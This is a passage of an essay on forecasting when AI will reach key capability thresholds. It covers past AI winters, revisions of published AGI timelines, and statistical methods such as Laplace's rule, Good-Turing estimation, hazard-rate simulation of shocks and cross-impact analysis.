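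AI funding recovered in the early 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Japan's government started a large AI project, and the United States and Britain responded with their own. In 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as good. Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI spending again. The field didn't fully recover until sometime in the 1990s.

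AI progress has slowed twice in seventy years, for roughly six years or more each time. Two AI winters are a very small sample, and historians disagree about when each began and ended, but the rate is still much higher than one in 400 years.

The AI winters reduced funding more than they slowed progress in capability. In 1986, researchers popularized backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train neural networks, and in 1989, in the middle of the second winter, researchers used it to read handwritten digits. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 grew out of a student project from the mid-1980s. Computers also kept getting cheaper throughout, because businesses and households were buying them for reasons unrelated to AI.

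A third AI winter would probably slow capability progress more than the first two did, because AI developers now pay for much of the world's most advanced computing hardware. However, it would also be harder to start. In the 1970s, a few officials could halt most of a country's AI research by cancelling grants, but today's leading companies get their money from customers and many investors.

### How far AI forecasts have moved

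Forecasters' revisions are another way to measure surprise. If a forecaster's odds are sensible, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and revisions should rarely be large compared with the uncertainty the forecaster stated.

AI researchers' forecasts changed a lot between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The main reason is probably that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The surveys asked much the same questions, so wording doesn't explain the change. But a different wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which suggests that respondents aren't very sure of these dates.

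The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often and explained them in more detail. In April 2025, this small research group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past median forecasts for AGI from two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported that both medians had moved earlier by about 1.5 years.

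| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the delay in the middle of this table. They compared 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, with new medians, which were always later. The real delay was two to four years, and much of it came from the authors' corrections. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's forecasting model shifted its results by roughly three to five years. Revisions therefore reflect mistakes in reasoning as well as shocks in the world, and a planner has to allow for both.

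Events played a larger part in the April 2026 reversal. The length of software tasks that AI could complete kept growing quickly with new models, and Kokotajlo cut its estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

In November the dates moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AGI, on their definition, would arrive before 2028.

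Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. One surprise doesn't prove that their odds were bad, since anyone who makes 25 forecasts at 4 per cent should expect one to come true. But this one concerned the part of the forecast that matters most. Over two years, the group's dates moved about three years later and then about three years earlier, so a planner shouldn't expect the latest ones to stay the same.

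Comparing forecasts with what happened would be better, but Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. The institute later scored the tournament's short-range questions and found that both skilled forecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. Experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and skilled forecasters gave 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

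Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they expected too much for that year. Early 2026 brought an error in the other direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest software task that AI would complete about half the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was 40. When the forecast was made, the best model managed about five hours. Within about a month, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, which, measured in doublings, was more than half of the progress expected for the whole year.

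### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Other people have also moved to early dates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

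The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. That is 13 years after Kokotajlo's date, but the two dates may not be comparable, because Patel doesn't define full automation and it may include physical work. Both men also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which is a fairer comparison. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. This disagreement may not matter much to someone ordering a ship today, since even 2040 falls well within the ship's working life.

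The early forecasts support one another less than one might expect from their number. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people most worried about these risks form a small circle, and that many of their premises remain contested. Most of these people were also reacting to the same METR report. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, many of these forecasts will shift to later dates together.

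There is also evidence against the trends that these forecasts extend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. Naam adds that at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predict. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on task length, but a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which relies on other evidence.

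The AI Futures Project's dates also leave out slowdowns caused by laws or treaties. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) makes its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who thinks such a slowdown might happen has to add that possibility separately.

### Leaving room for shocks nobody has listed

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a short record into a probability. If an event has happened in $s$ of $n$ periods, the chance that it happens in the next period is

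$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before looking at the record, that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. AI winters began in two of the seven decades since 1956, so the chance that another begins in the next decade is (2 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about 33 per cent.

The rule never gives a probability of zero, so forecasters can use it for events that haven't happened yet, but the answer depends heavily on when they start counting. Governments have never agreed a binding international pause on AI development. Counting from 1956, 70 years without one give a chance of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, for next year. Counting from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, four years without one give a chance of 1/6, or 17 per cent. The first number is probably too low, because hardly anyone wanted a pause for most of those years. The second is based on almost no data.

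Unlike Laplace's rule, widening a forecast by past errors doesn't require the forecaster to name an event or class of events. The forecaster collects earlier forecasts made about as far ahead, works out how many years before or after its forecast date each event happened, and applies the same spread to the new forecast. As an invented example, suppose the events in nine past forecasts happened between three years before and six years after their forecast dates. A new forecast of 2030 then becomes a range from 2027 to 2036.

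A forecast should leave some probability outside even that range. If the next error comes from the same process as the nine past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being the earliest and a 1 in 10 chance of being the latest, so the range should get 80 per cent of the probability, with 10 per cent on each side. With $n$ past errors, the share outside the range is $2/(n+1)$.

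Nobody can properly measure the error in AGI forecasts, because no forecast with a distant date has come true or has enough comparable predecessors. The size of forecasters' revisions is a substitute, though it probably understates the error, since the latest forecast may be wrong too. In practice, forecasters adjust their probabilities by judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of fully automated coding, 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, were overconfident, and cut them to 60 and 80 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and reserves some of the remaining 25 per cent for the possibility of being wrong about everything.

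These adjustments can matter far more than the median date. In the August forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, about two years apart. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070, so a planner who read only the medians would miss a forty-year disagreement about how late the technology might arrive.

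Lifland and Halstead both treated unknown problems as a reason to forecast later dates. That is sensible up to a point, because large projects often run into unforeseen delays, and Lifland's earlier adjustment toward later dates seems to have worked well. But the surprise in November 2026 was that progress had sped up. Allowing for unknowns therefore needs to make early dates more likely as well as late ones.

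The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It is $n_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of events on record and $n_1$ is the number that are the only one of their kind. For example, if a forecaster lists 20 past breaks in trends and 7 are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next break will be of a new kind is about 7/20, or 35 per cent.

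Suppose one break is removed at random from the list of 20. In 7 cases out of 20, it resembles none of the others, so it would have been new to somebody who knew only those 19. The next break should be new about as often, or roughly 35 per cent of the time. If the forecaster expects 1.3 breaks of familiar kinds per decade, and these make up the other 65 per cent of the total, then the total is $1.3/0.65 = 2$ per decade, of which 0.7 will be of new kinds.

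The share of surprises that are one-offs depends on how they are grouped. Two of AI Impacts' ten large, robust events were transatlantic telegraph cables and the other eight were all different technologies, so 80 per cent were one-offs when grouped by technology. Grouping them by cause, such as a new physical principle or an unusually determined engineer, would give a much lower share. AI Impacts also searched many different fields, which makes one-offs more common.

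A forecaster's list may also already include kinds of event that have never happened. A war over Taiwan that halted chip production would be new to the record, for example, but planners already list it. If the forecaster's list covers half of the new kinds of event that might happen, the invented 35 per cent falls to about 17 per cent. Good-Turing also doesn't estimate whether an unlisted shock would speed up or slow down progress, or by how much, so the forecaster still has to guess.

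### Why AI may not follow the record

All these methods assume that the next period will be like the earlier ones. Laplace's rule assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. Past errors are a good guide only if the new forecast is about as hard as the old ones, and Good-Turing estimation assumes that the same mixture of causes will keep producing breaks.

AI could violate these assumptions in several ways, most importantly because AI now helps to improve AI, whereas telegraph cables did little to help people invent faster ones. If this feedback continues, surprises that greatly speed up progress should become more common, and estimates based on the 1850s or even the 2010s would understate how often they occur.

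Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often breakthroughs happen. If researchers now do twice as much work in a year, they have about twice as many chances to find a new method, so a yearly rate based on earlier history will be too low. Wars and elections won't speed up in the same way, so a forecaster who raises the rate of technical breakthroughs should usually leave the rate of political shocks unchanged.

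AI development also depends unusually heavily on one company, the chipmaker TSMC. The 21 areas that AI Impacts studied were mostly unrelated, so a failure in bridge building did not affect superconductors. A failure at TSMC, however, would set back nearly every measure of AI progress at once, so a forecaster who averaged over many separate trends would badly underestimate the damage one event could do.

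People also react to AI forecasts. Lifland and colleagues followed their November dates with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments acted on that call, the forecast would help cause a slowdown it had left out, and its dates would be wrong even if its technical reasoning was right.

These problems don't all shift the estimate in the same direction, so there is no simple correction. A forecaster can start from the historical rate, adjust it separately for each reason, and record the size of each adjustment. For example, they might start with a 33 per cent chance of a new AI winter in the next decade, lower it because the companies have real revenue, and raise it because they have committed to spend so much. Someone who disagrees with the result can then see which step they dispute.

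## Putting several uncertain shocks into one forecast

A forecaster who has a list of shocks, with a rough rate and speed multiplier for each, still has to combine them to forecast when AI will reach a given threshold. One way is to model the threshold as some distance ahead, with AI moving toward it at a speed that shocks change at unknown dates. The forecast is then a spread of possible crossing dates instead of the baseline's single date.

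In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that uses the same idea. Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, which is roughly the distance divided by the average speed. The distance was a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or four factors of ten. If AI didn't help with the research, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year, so the transition would take eight years. Davidson's full model let the speed change as AI took over more of the work, and shocks can also change it.

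### Progress is speed added up over time

Distance to the threshold is easiest to measure in years of normal progress. All numbers in the example used from here on are invented. The threshold is 6 years away at normal speed. An accelerator would permanently double that speed, and a decelerator would permanently halve it.

If shock $i$ arrives at time $t_i$ and has speed multiplier $m_i$, the speed at time $t$ is the product of the multipliers of all the shocks that have arrived by then:

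$$s(t) = \prod_{i:\,t_i \le t} m_i$$

Progress by time $T$ is the speed added up from the start:

$$P(T) = \int_0^T s(t)\,dt$$

AI crosses the threshold at the first $T$ where $P(T) = 6$. With no shocks, the speed is always 1, so the baseline forecast is year 6.

Suppose the accelerator comes in year 2 and the decelerator in year 4. AI covers 2 units in the first two years and 4 in the next two, so it crosses the threshold in year 4, just as the decelerator arrives. If the decelerator comes in year 2 and the accelerator in year 4, AI covers 2 units in the first two years and 1 in the next two. It then returns to normal speed with 3 units to go, so it crosses in year 7.

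The same two shocks on the same two dates therefore give answers three years apart, depending on which comes first. Once both have arrived, the speed is 1 in either case, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the whole difference comes from the gap between them. Each year spent at double speed brings the crossing forward by a year, and each year spent at half speed pushes it back by six months. A slowdown can still shift the date more, because it can last longer. An accelerator alone on the first day would bring the crossing forward by 3 years, while a decelerator alone would delay it by 6.

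Multiplying the speeds means assuming that a chip shortage halves the pace whether or not AI is already speeding up research, which may well be false.

### Random dates

The arrival dates are unknown, so each shock gets a hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is a constant $h$, the chance that the shock has not arrived by time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$. In the example, the accelerator has a rate of 0.15 a year and the decelerator 0.10. The chance of arrival within one year is therefore about 14 per cent for the accelerator and 9.5 per cent for the decelerator, slightly below the rates.

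Real rates have to come from historical records and judgement, but people usually state their judgements as a probability by some date. If the chance of an event within $t$ years is $p$, the matching constant rate is

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{t}$$

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from the prediction market Manifold, where traders at the time gave a 22 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030. If 2027 ends without an invasion, the chance of one in the following two years is then 15/78, or 19 per cent, which is a rate of about 0.11 a year. The essay's author, who claims no special expertise on China, thought the 22 per cent a bit high, but these markets probably don't count a blockade, which could also cut off the chips.

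In the example, the two rates add up to 0.25 a year, so the chance that neither shock comes within 6 years is $e^{-0.25 \times 6}$, or 22 per cent. That is also the chance that the baseline date is right. The chance of at least one shock in that time is 78 per cent, and the first is the accelerator with probability 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. AI therefore crosses early with probability 0.6 × 78 per cent, or 47 per cent, and late with probability 31 per cent.

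The full spread looks like this, with rounded figures:

| When AI crosses the threshold | Chance |
|---|---|
| Within 4 years | 19% |
| After 4 years but before year 6 | 27% |
| In year 6 exactly, as in the baseline | 22% |
| After year 6 but within 8 years | 17% |
| After 8 years | 14% |

Shocks in both directions can leave the middle of a forecast almost unchanged and still make it much less reliable. The median of this spread is still exactly 6 years and the average is 5.9, so a best guess alone would hide the effect of the shocks. However, the baseline date is wrong nearly four times out of five, and the middle 80 per cent of the probability runs from 3.5 to 8.7 years.

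### Simulating it

Two shocks are few enough to solve exactly, which is where the figures above come from. With a dozen, it is much easier to simulate:

1. For each shock, draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and set the arrival date to $-\ln(U)/h$.
2. Sort the shocks by date.
3. Start with no progress and a speed of 1. Move forward to the next shock, adding the speed times the years that have passed.
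4. If the total reaches 6 on the way, work out the exact date and stop. Otherwise multiply the speed by the shock's multiplier and go back to step 3. After the last shock, carry on at the final speed until the total reaches 6.
5. Do all of this 10,000 times and count how many runs cross by each date.

For example, draws of 0.74 for the accelerator and 0.67 for the decelerator give arrival times of 2.0 and 4.0 years, so that run crosses in year 4. With 10,000 runs, the random error in the 22 per cent figure is less than one percentage point either way, much smaller than the error in the guessed inputs.

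Forecasters also disagree about the baseline, so in practice each run should start by drawing the distance from a range. Keeping the distance at 6 here makes the effect of the shocks easier to see.

### Halts that end

Many decelerators are temporary, and how long a shock lasts can matter as much as how likely it is. A halt multiplies speed by 0 for some period, after which the old speed returns. If a two-year halt replaces the permanent decelerator in the example and nothing else happens, AI crosses in year 8. If there is only one halt, that is also the latest possible date, whereas the permanent decelerator could delay the crossing until year 12. The 14 per cent chance of crossing after year 8 therefore disappears.

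A two-year halt can delay AI by less than two years if progress speeds up afterward. Suppose AI progress stops from year 2 to year 4, and the accelerator doubles its speed from year 5. AI then crosses the threshold after 6.5 years instead of 5.5. The delay is only one year because AI makes up the 2 units of progress lost in the halt at double speed. If the accelerator had come in year 1, before the halt, the delay would have been the full two years.

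Nobody knows how long a halt would last either. The Taiwan essay cites one report's estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a bleaker prediction from a separate discussion that chip production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The simulation can draw the length at random, for instance by giving the end of the halt its own hazard rate. A rate of 0.5 a year gives an average length of two years and an 8 per cent chance of more than five.

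Halts can also recur. If there is no accelerator and two-year halts begin at a rate of 0.10 a year while work is under way, there will be an average of 0.6 halts over the 6 years of work, causing an average delay of 1.2 years. There is a 12 per cent chance of two or more halts, which would put the crossing in year 10 or later.

### Shocks that depend on the stage AI has reached

The effect of losing chips probably depends on how advanced AI is at the time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the simulation behind the forecasts described in the previous section, further gains in automated coding matter less over time because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. So a chip shortage could slow progress more once AI does most of the research than it would have earlier.

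Suppose that losing chips halves the speed until AI has covered 4 of the 6 units, and cuts it to a quarter after that. If the loss comes in year 2 and nothing else happens, AI needs 4 years to cover the next two units and 8 years for the last two, so it crosses in year 14. If the speed had stayed at half, it would have crossed in year 10. In the equations, speed now depends on progress as well as time, $dP/dt = s(t, P)$. The only change to the simulation is to treat the moment AI reaches 4 units as another event at which the speed may change.

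The hazard rate can also depend on the stage. A war or a new law can come at any time, but AI can't take over AI research until it is good enough. If that accelerator can't arrive until AI has covered 3 units, the earliest possible crossing moves from year 3 to year 4.5. A decelerator in year 2 then slows AI directly and also delays the accelerator's earliest arrival, because AI reaches 3 units in year 4 instead of year 3. Two shocks that looked separate now affect each other, and a later section covers other ways this happens.

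### When the hazard rate is a guess

Forecasters who estimate a rate of 0.10 events per year are rarely sure of it, and for the same average rate, that uncertainty raises the chance of no event. If the rate is exactly 0.10, the chance of no event in ten years is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, it still averages 0.10, but the chance of no event is 82 per cent at the lower rate and 17 per cent at the higher one, for an average of 49 per cent.

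This happens because the chance of a quiet decade rises by more when the rate is lower than it falls when the rate is higher by the same amount. A smooth spread of rates does the same thing. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so that low rates are the most likely but much higher ones are possible, the chance of no event by time $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\mu}e^{-h/\mu}\,e^{-ht}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+\mu t}$$

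With $\mu = 0.10$ and $t = 10$, that is 50 per cent, against 37 for the fixed rate.

If an event can recur, uncertainty about its rate makes decades with many events more likely, as well as quiet ones. The chance of three or more events in ten years rises from 8 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The average is still one event per decade, so this uncertainty is no reason to expect fewer surprises overall.

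Doubt about the rate also lets the forecaster learn from quiet years. After ten of them, somebody who was certain of a rate of 0.10 will still expect 0.10, while somebody who started with the exponential spread will have lowered the expected rate to $\mu/(1+\mu t)$, or 0.05, because quiet years are more common when the true rate is low. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, and the formula gives a version of this rule. If a trend is ten years old and the expected rate of a break is one in ten years, the trend has an even chance of surviving another ten.

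If both rates in the running example follow exponential distributions with the same means as before, the chance that neither shock comes within 6 years rises from 22 per cent to 33 per cent. The baseline date is still wrong about two times out of three, because at least one shock comes in that period.

In a simulation, the forecaster should draw the rate once at the start of each run and keep it. Drawing a new rate every year understates the uncertainty, because high and low years mostly cancel out within a run. The chance of a quiet decade is then 39 per cent, almost the same as with a fixed rate.

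### What the published models leave out

Almost all the uncertainty in the best-known models of AI progress is about how AI development works. Forecasters run these models thousands of times with different values for inputs such as the returns to research, but they don't simulate a war or a ban starting at a random date during a run.

The AI Futures Project allows for slower growth in compute, investment and staff as these run into limits. Those limits bend the trend gradually, unlike a shock, which may or may not happen. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether to treat new ways of building AI as having a percentage chance per year of changing the trend's slope. That is equivalent to a hazard rate and a speed multiplier, but Kokotajlo raised it as a question about how to extend the trend and didn't settle it.

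In August 2026, Halstead came closer to including shocks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how Halstead took the finished runs and capped the time AI could take to go from automated coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. Each run had an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. Separately, a quarter of the runs got a minimum of six months. Like shocks, these adjustments were random and varied from run to run. But they represented factors missing from the model rather than outside events. The caps stood in for faster hardware research and production, and the minimum stood in for unknown bottlenecks in research.

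The group didn't decide to leave deliberate slowdowns out of its dates until that update. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought about it much, and some were explicitly leaving them out. The update also added a more detailed simulation of training runs, partly so that the group could predict the effect of a policy that cut developers' compute. Readers can therefore get an estimate of the policy's effect, but they have to judge for themselves how likely it is to be adopted.

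Davidson's model similarly draws its inputs at random but ignores the lag between developing and deploying AI, along with other delays, which Davidson lists among its limitations. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to allow for such lags and for sudden jumps that the model couldn't represent. For tasks in the general economy, the model's median time from 20 per cent automation to full automation was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. Davidson's adjusted figures were 3, 0.3 and 20. The adjustment barely changed the median but widened the range at both ends, as the two shocks did in the invented forecast.

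Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), lets users adjust the most by hand. They can cap the size of training runs, tax hardware, make it costlier to expand the supply of chips, or simulate a breakthrough in chipmaking. An optional add-on makes investors uncertain about how much compute it will take to automate each share of tasks, and lets them revise their beliefs as they see results. This can produce surprises about AI itself, but not about events such as a war. In the default version, investors have perfect foresight, so they presumably plan around any cap the user sets. A real ban would surprise investors who had already committed money, and would probably waste more of it.

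It is reasonable to leave outside shocks out of a model, because they would make it harder to see what drives the results, and people who know a lot about training AI may know little about the Taiwan Strait. The Taiwan essay accepts this, but asks forecasters to state the omission clearly and to give rough odds where the chances are significant. Its author had seen little of either in AI forecasting. The AI Futures Project now states the omission, but Lifland and colleagues give no odds of a slowdown with their November dates.

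The essay also rightly points out that it was fairly safe to ignore a war unrelated to AI while many people expected AI to take off around 2027, because there was little time for one to start. The case for including it grew stronger when some of those forecasts moved into the 2030s. At a rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that a shock arrives is 18 per cent over two years and 63 per cent over ten. Now that many forecasts have moved back to 2027 or 2028, outside shocks matter less to anyone who trusts those dates, though they matter as much as before to anyone who expects AI to take off in 2040.

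A reader can add shocks to a published forecast by using the number of years until its date as the distance. If the forecast puts an event 6 years away assuming no slowdown, the distance is 6 years, and the simulation adds the slowdowns. The reader should leave out of the simulation anything the forecast already includes, such as AI speeding up AI research in the AI Futures Project's model.

### Are invented rates worse than none?

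The main objection to this approach is that the rates are made up. Nobody knows that the hazard rate of an AI accelerator is 0.15, and using that number in an integral doesn't make it more accurate. It may even make things worse, since a reader who would have distrusted the guess might trust a chart with percentiles. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities.

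The objection is right about how to present the results. "About one in five" is a fair description of the 22 per cent, and a decimal place would be silly. But leaving a shock out means guessing that its rate is zero, which for most of the shocks on the list is a worse guess than 0.10. The models that leave shocks out also rest partly on made-up numbers. The AI Futures Project describes the parameters it couldn't base on data as intuitive guesses.

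The simplest way for a forecaster to find out which guesses matter is to change one at a time and see how far the answer moves. The table shows this test for two results from the running example, with fixed hazard rates and permanent shocks.

| Guess that changes | Chance AI crosses within 4 years | Chance AI crosses after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 14% |
| Accelerator's rate 0.075 instead of 0.15 | 10% | 21% |
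| Accelerator's rate 0.30 | 34% | 6% |
| Decelerator's rate 0.05 instead of 0.10 | 22% | 8% |
| Decelerator's rate 0.20 | 14% | 24% |
| Accelerator multiplies speed by 1.5 instead of 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Accelerator multiplies speed by 4 | 35% | 11% |
| Decelerator multiplies speed by 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 22% | 0% |
| Decelerator multiplies speed by 0.25 | 19% | 32% |

The chance of an early crossing depends mostly on the guesses about the accelerator. Changing any of the table's guesses about the decelerator moves that chance by no more than about five percentage points. A navy that mainly fears a rival getting powerful AI early should therefore focus on estimating the accelerator's rate and size, and a rough guess about the decelerator is enough. For somebody who would suffer if AI came late, the most important number is how much the decelerator slows progress.

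The two zeros appear because the model assumes the accelerator multiplies speed by exactly 1.5. Even the fastest run then takes 4 years, so the model gives no chance of anything faster, which nobody should believe. The zeros disappear if each run draws the multiplier from a range.

Guesses can also be wrong in the same direction. Someone who is too cautious about how soon AI will automate research may well be too cautious about how much difference it will make, so a forecaster should test both changes together as well as separately. Doubling the accelerator's rate raises the chance of an early crossing to 34 per cent, and doubling its multiplier raises it to 35 per cent, but doubling both raises it to 58 per cent.

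Some conclusions hold under almost any reasonable guess about the rates. The baseline date is more likely wrong than right if the shocks' combined rate is above about 0.12 a year, which is less than half the total in the example. People who disagree about every individual rate might still agree that the total exceeds that.

The forecaster can also check the guesses against events. If three years pass without a shock, they can discard every run with a shock in those years and use the rest. With fixed rates, the chance that the baseline date is right then rises from 22 to 47 per cent. If both rates have the exponential spread, it rises from 33 to 62 per cent, because the quiet years are also evidence that the rates are low.

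In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their own model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, which implies slower growth than most of those runs had, the median date moved later.

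That case also shows a limit of sensitivity tests. Very few of the original runs had a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied. When so few runs match the evidence, those runs may be the right ones, or the model may be wrong in a way that none of the runs could reveal. Lifland and colleagues examined changes to both the parameters and the model itself but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. Epoch AI likewise notes that trying a range of values for each input in GATE can't fully make up for something the model leaves out or gets wrong.

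The invented example has this kind of flaw because it draws the two arrival dates independently. Changing the rates or the multipliers would not show what happens if one shock makes the other more likely.

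## Shocks that make one another more or less likely

Treating shocks as independent is convenient, but it can give badly wrong odds for futures in which several things happen at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two decelerators each have a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent. If each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but either one happening raises the chance of the other to 60 per cent, the chance of both is 12 per cent. The chance of at least one falls from 36 to 28 per cent, because the shocks tend to happen together. The average number of shocks per decade is 0.4 in both cases, but a planner facing linked shocks would see fewer bad decades, and those decades would be worse on average.

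One shock may cause another, as when a war frightens investors, or the two may share a cause. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) gives the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm in the same building, which tend to go off together even though neither sets off the other. Similarly, a run of disappointing AI models could both crash AI shares and make governments lose interest in restricting AI.

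### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to work out how events affect one another's chances. According to Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), they first used it in *Future*, a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play many rounds and count how often each event occurred.

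Analysts begin by listing events, usually between 10 and 40. Events left off the list can't influence the result. They then ask experts how likely each event is, and must specify what to assume about the other events. Some analysts ask for the chance of each event if none of the others happens, then adjust it in later steps. Others ask for an overall chance that already allows for the other events, and use the later steps mainly to check whether the answers are consistent.

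Next comes a question about every pair: if event B happens, what is the new probability of event A? If the experts gave overall chances, only some answers are possible. In Gordon's example, A has a 50 per cent chance and B has 60. Out of 100 possible futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. The chance of A given B is therefore at least 10/60, or 17 per cent, and at most 50/60, or 83 per cent. In general,

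$$\frac{P(A)+P(B)-1}{P(B)} \;\le\; P(A \mid B) \;\le\; \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

with 0 and 1 as the limits if the formula goes beyond them. An expert who says that B rules out A has to change one of the three numbers. Gordon thought that making people notice and fix such conflicts was one of the main benefits of the method.

In the last step, the simulation, the computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the chances of the other events. It continues until every event has been determined, then repeats the process many times and counts the results. The adjustments are made to the odds, $p/(1-p)$, because doubling a probability of 80 per cent would give an impossible 160 per cent, whereas doubling its odds from 4 to 8 gives 89 per cent.

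Analysts can then change one number and run the simulation again. In Gordon's chemical industry example, the chance of declining returns on conventional research rises from 20 to 29 per cent under the assumption that governments intervene more in innovation.

### A crash and automated research

A case with two events is small enough to do by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a market crash has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the next few years. AI companies have a 20 per cent chance of automating AI research if there is a crash, because they would have less money for compute, and a 50 per cent chance if there isn't. The overall chance of automated research is

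$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.41$$

The chance of both events is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Multiplying their overall chances, as if the events were independent, would give 0.3 × 0.41, or 12.3 per cent, which is about twice as high.

| What happens | With the link | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6% | 12.3% |
| Crash only | 24% | 17.7% |
| Automated research only | 35% | 28.7% |
| Neither | 35% | 41.3% |

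The link between a crash and automated research makes the forecast less certain. A crash slows AI progress and automated research speeds it up, so they partly cancel out if both happen. The link raises the chance that exactly one happens to 59 per cent, from 46 per cent if they were independent.

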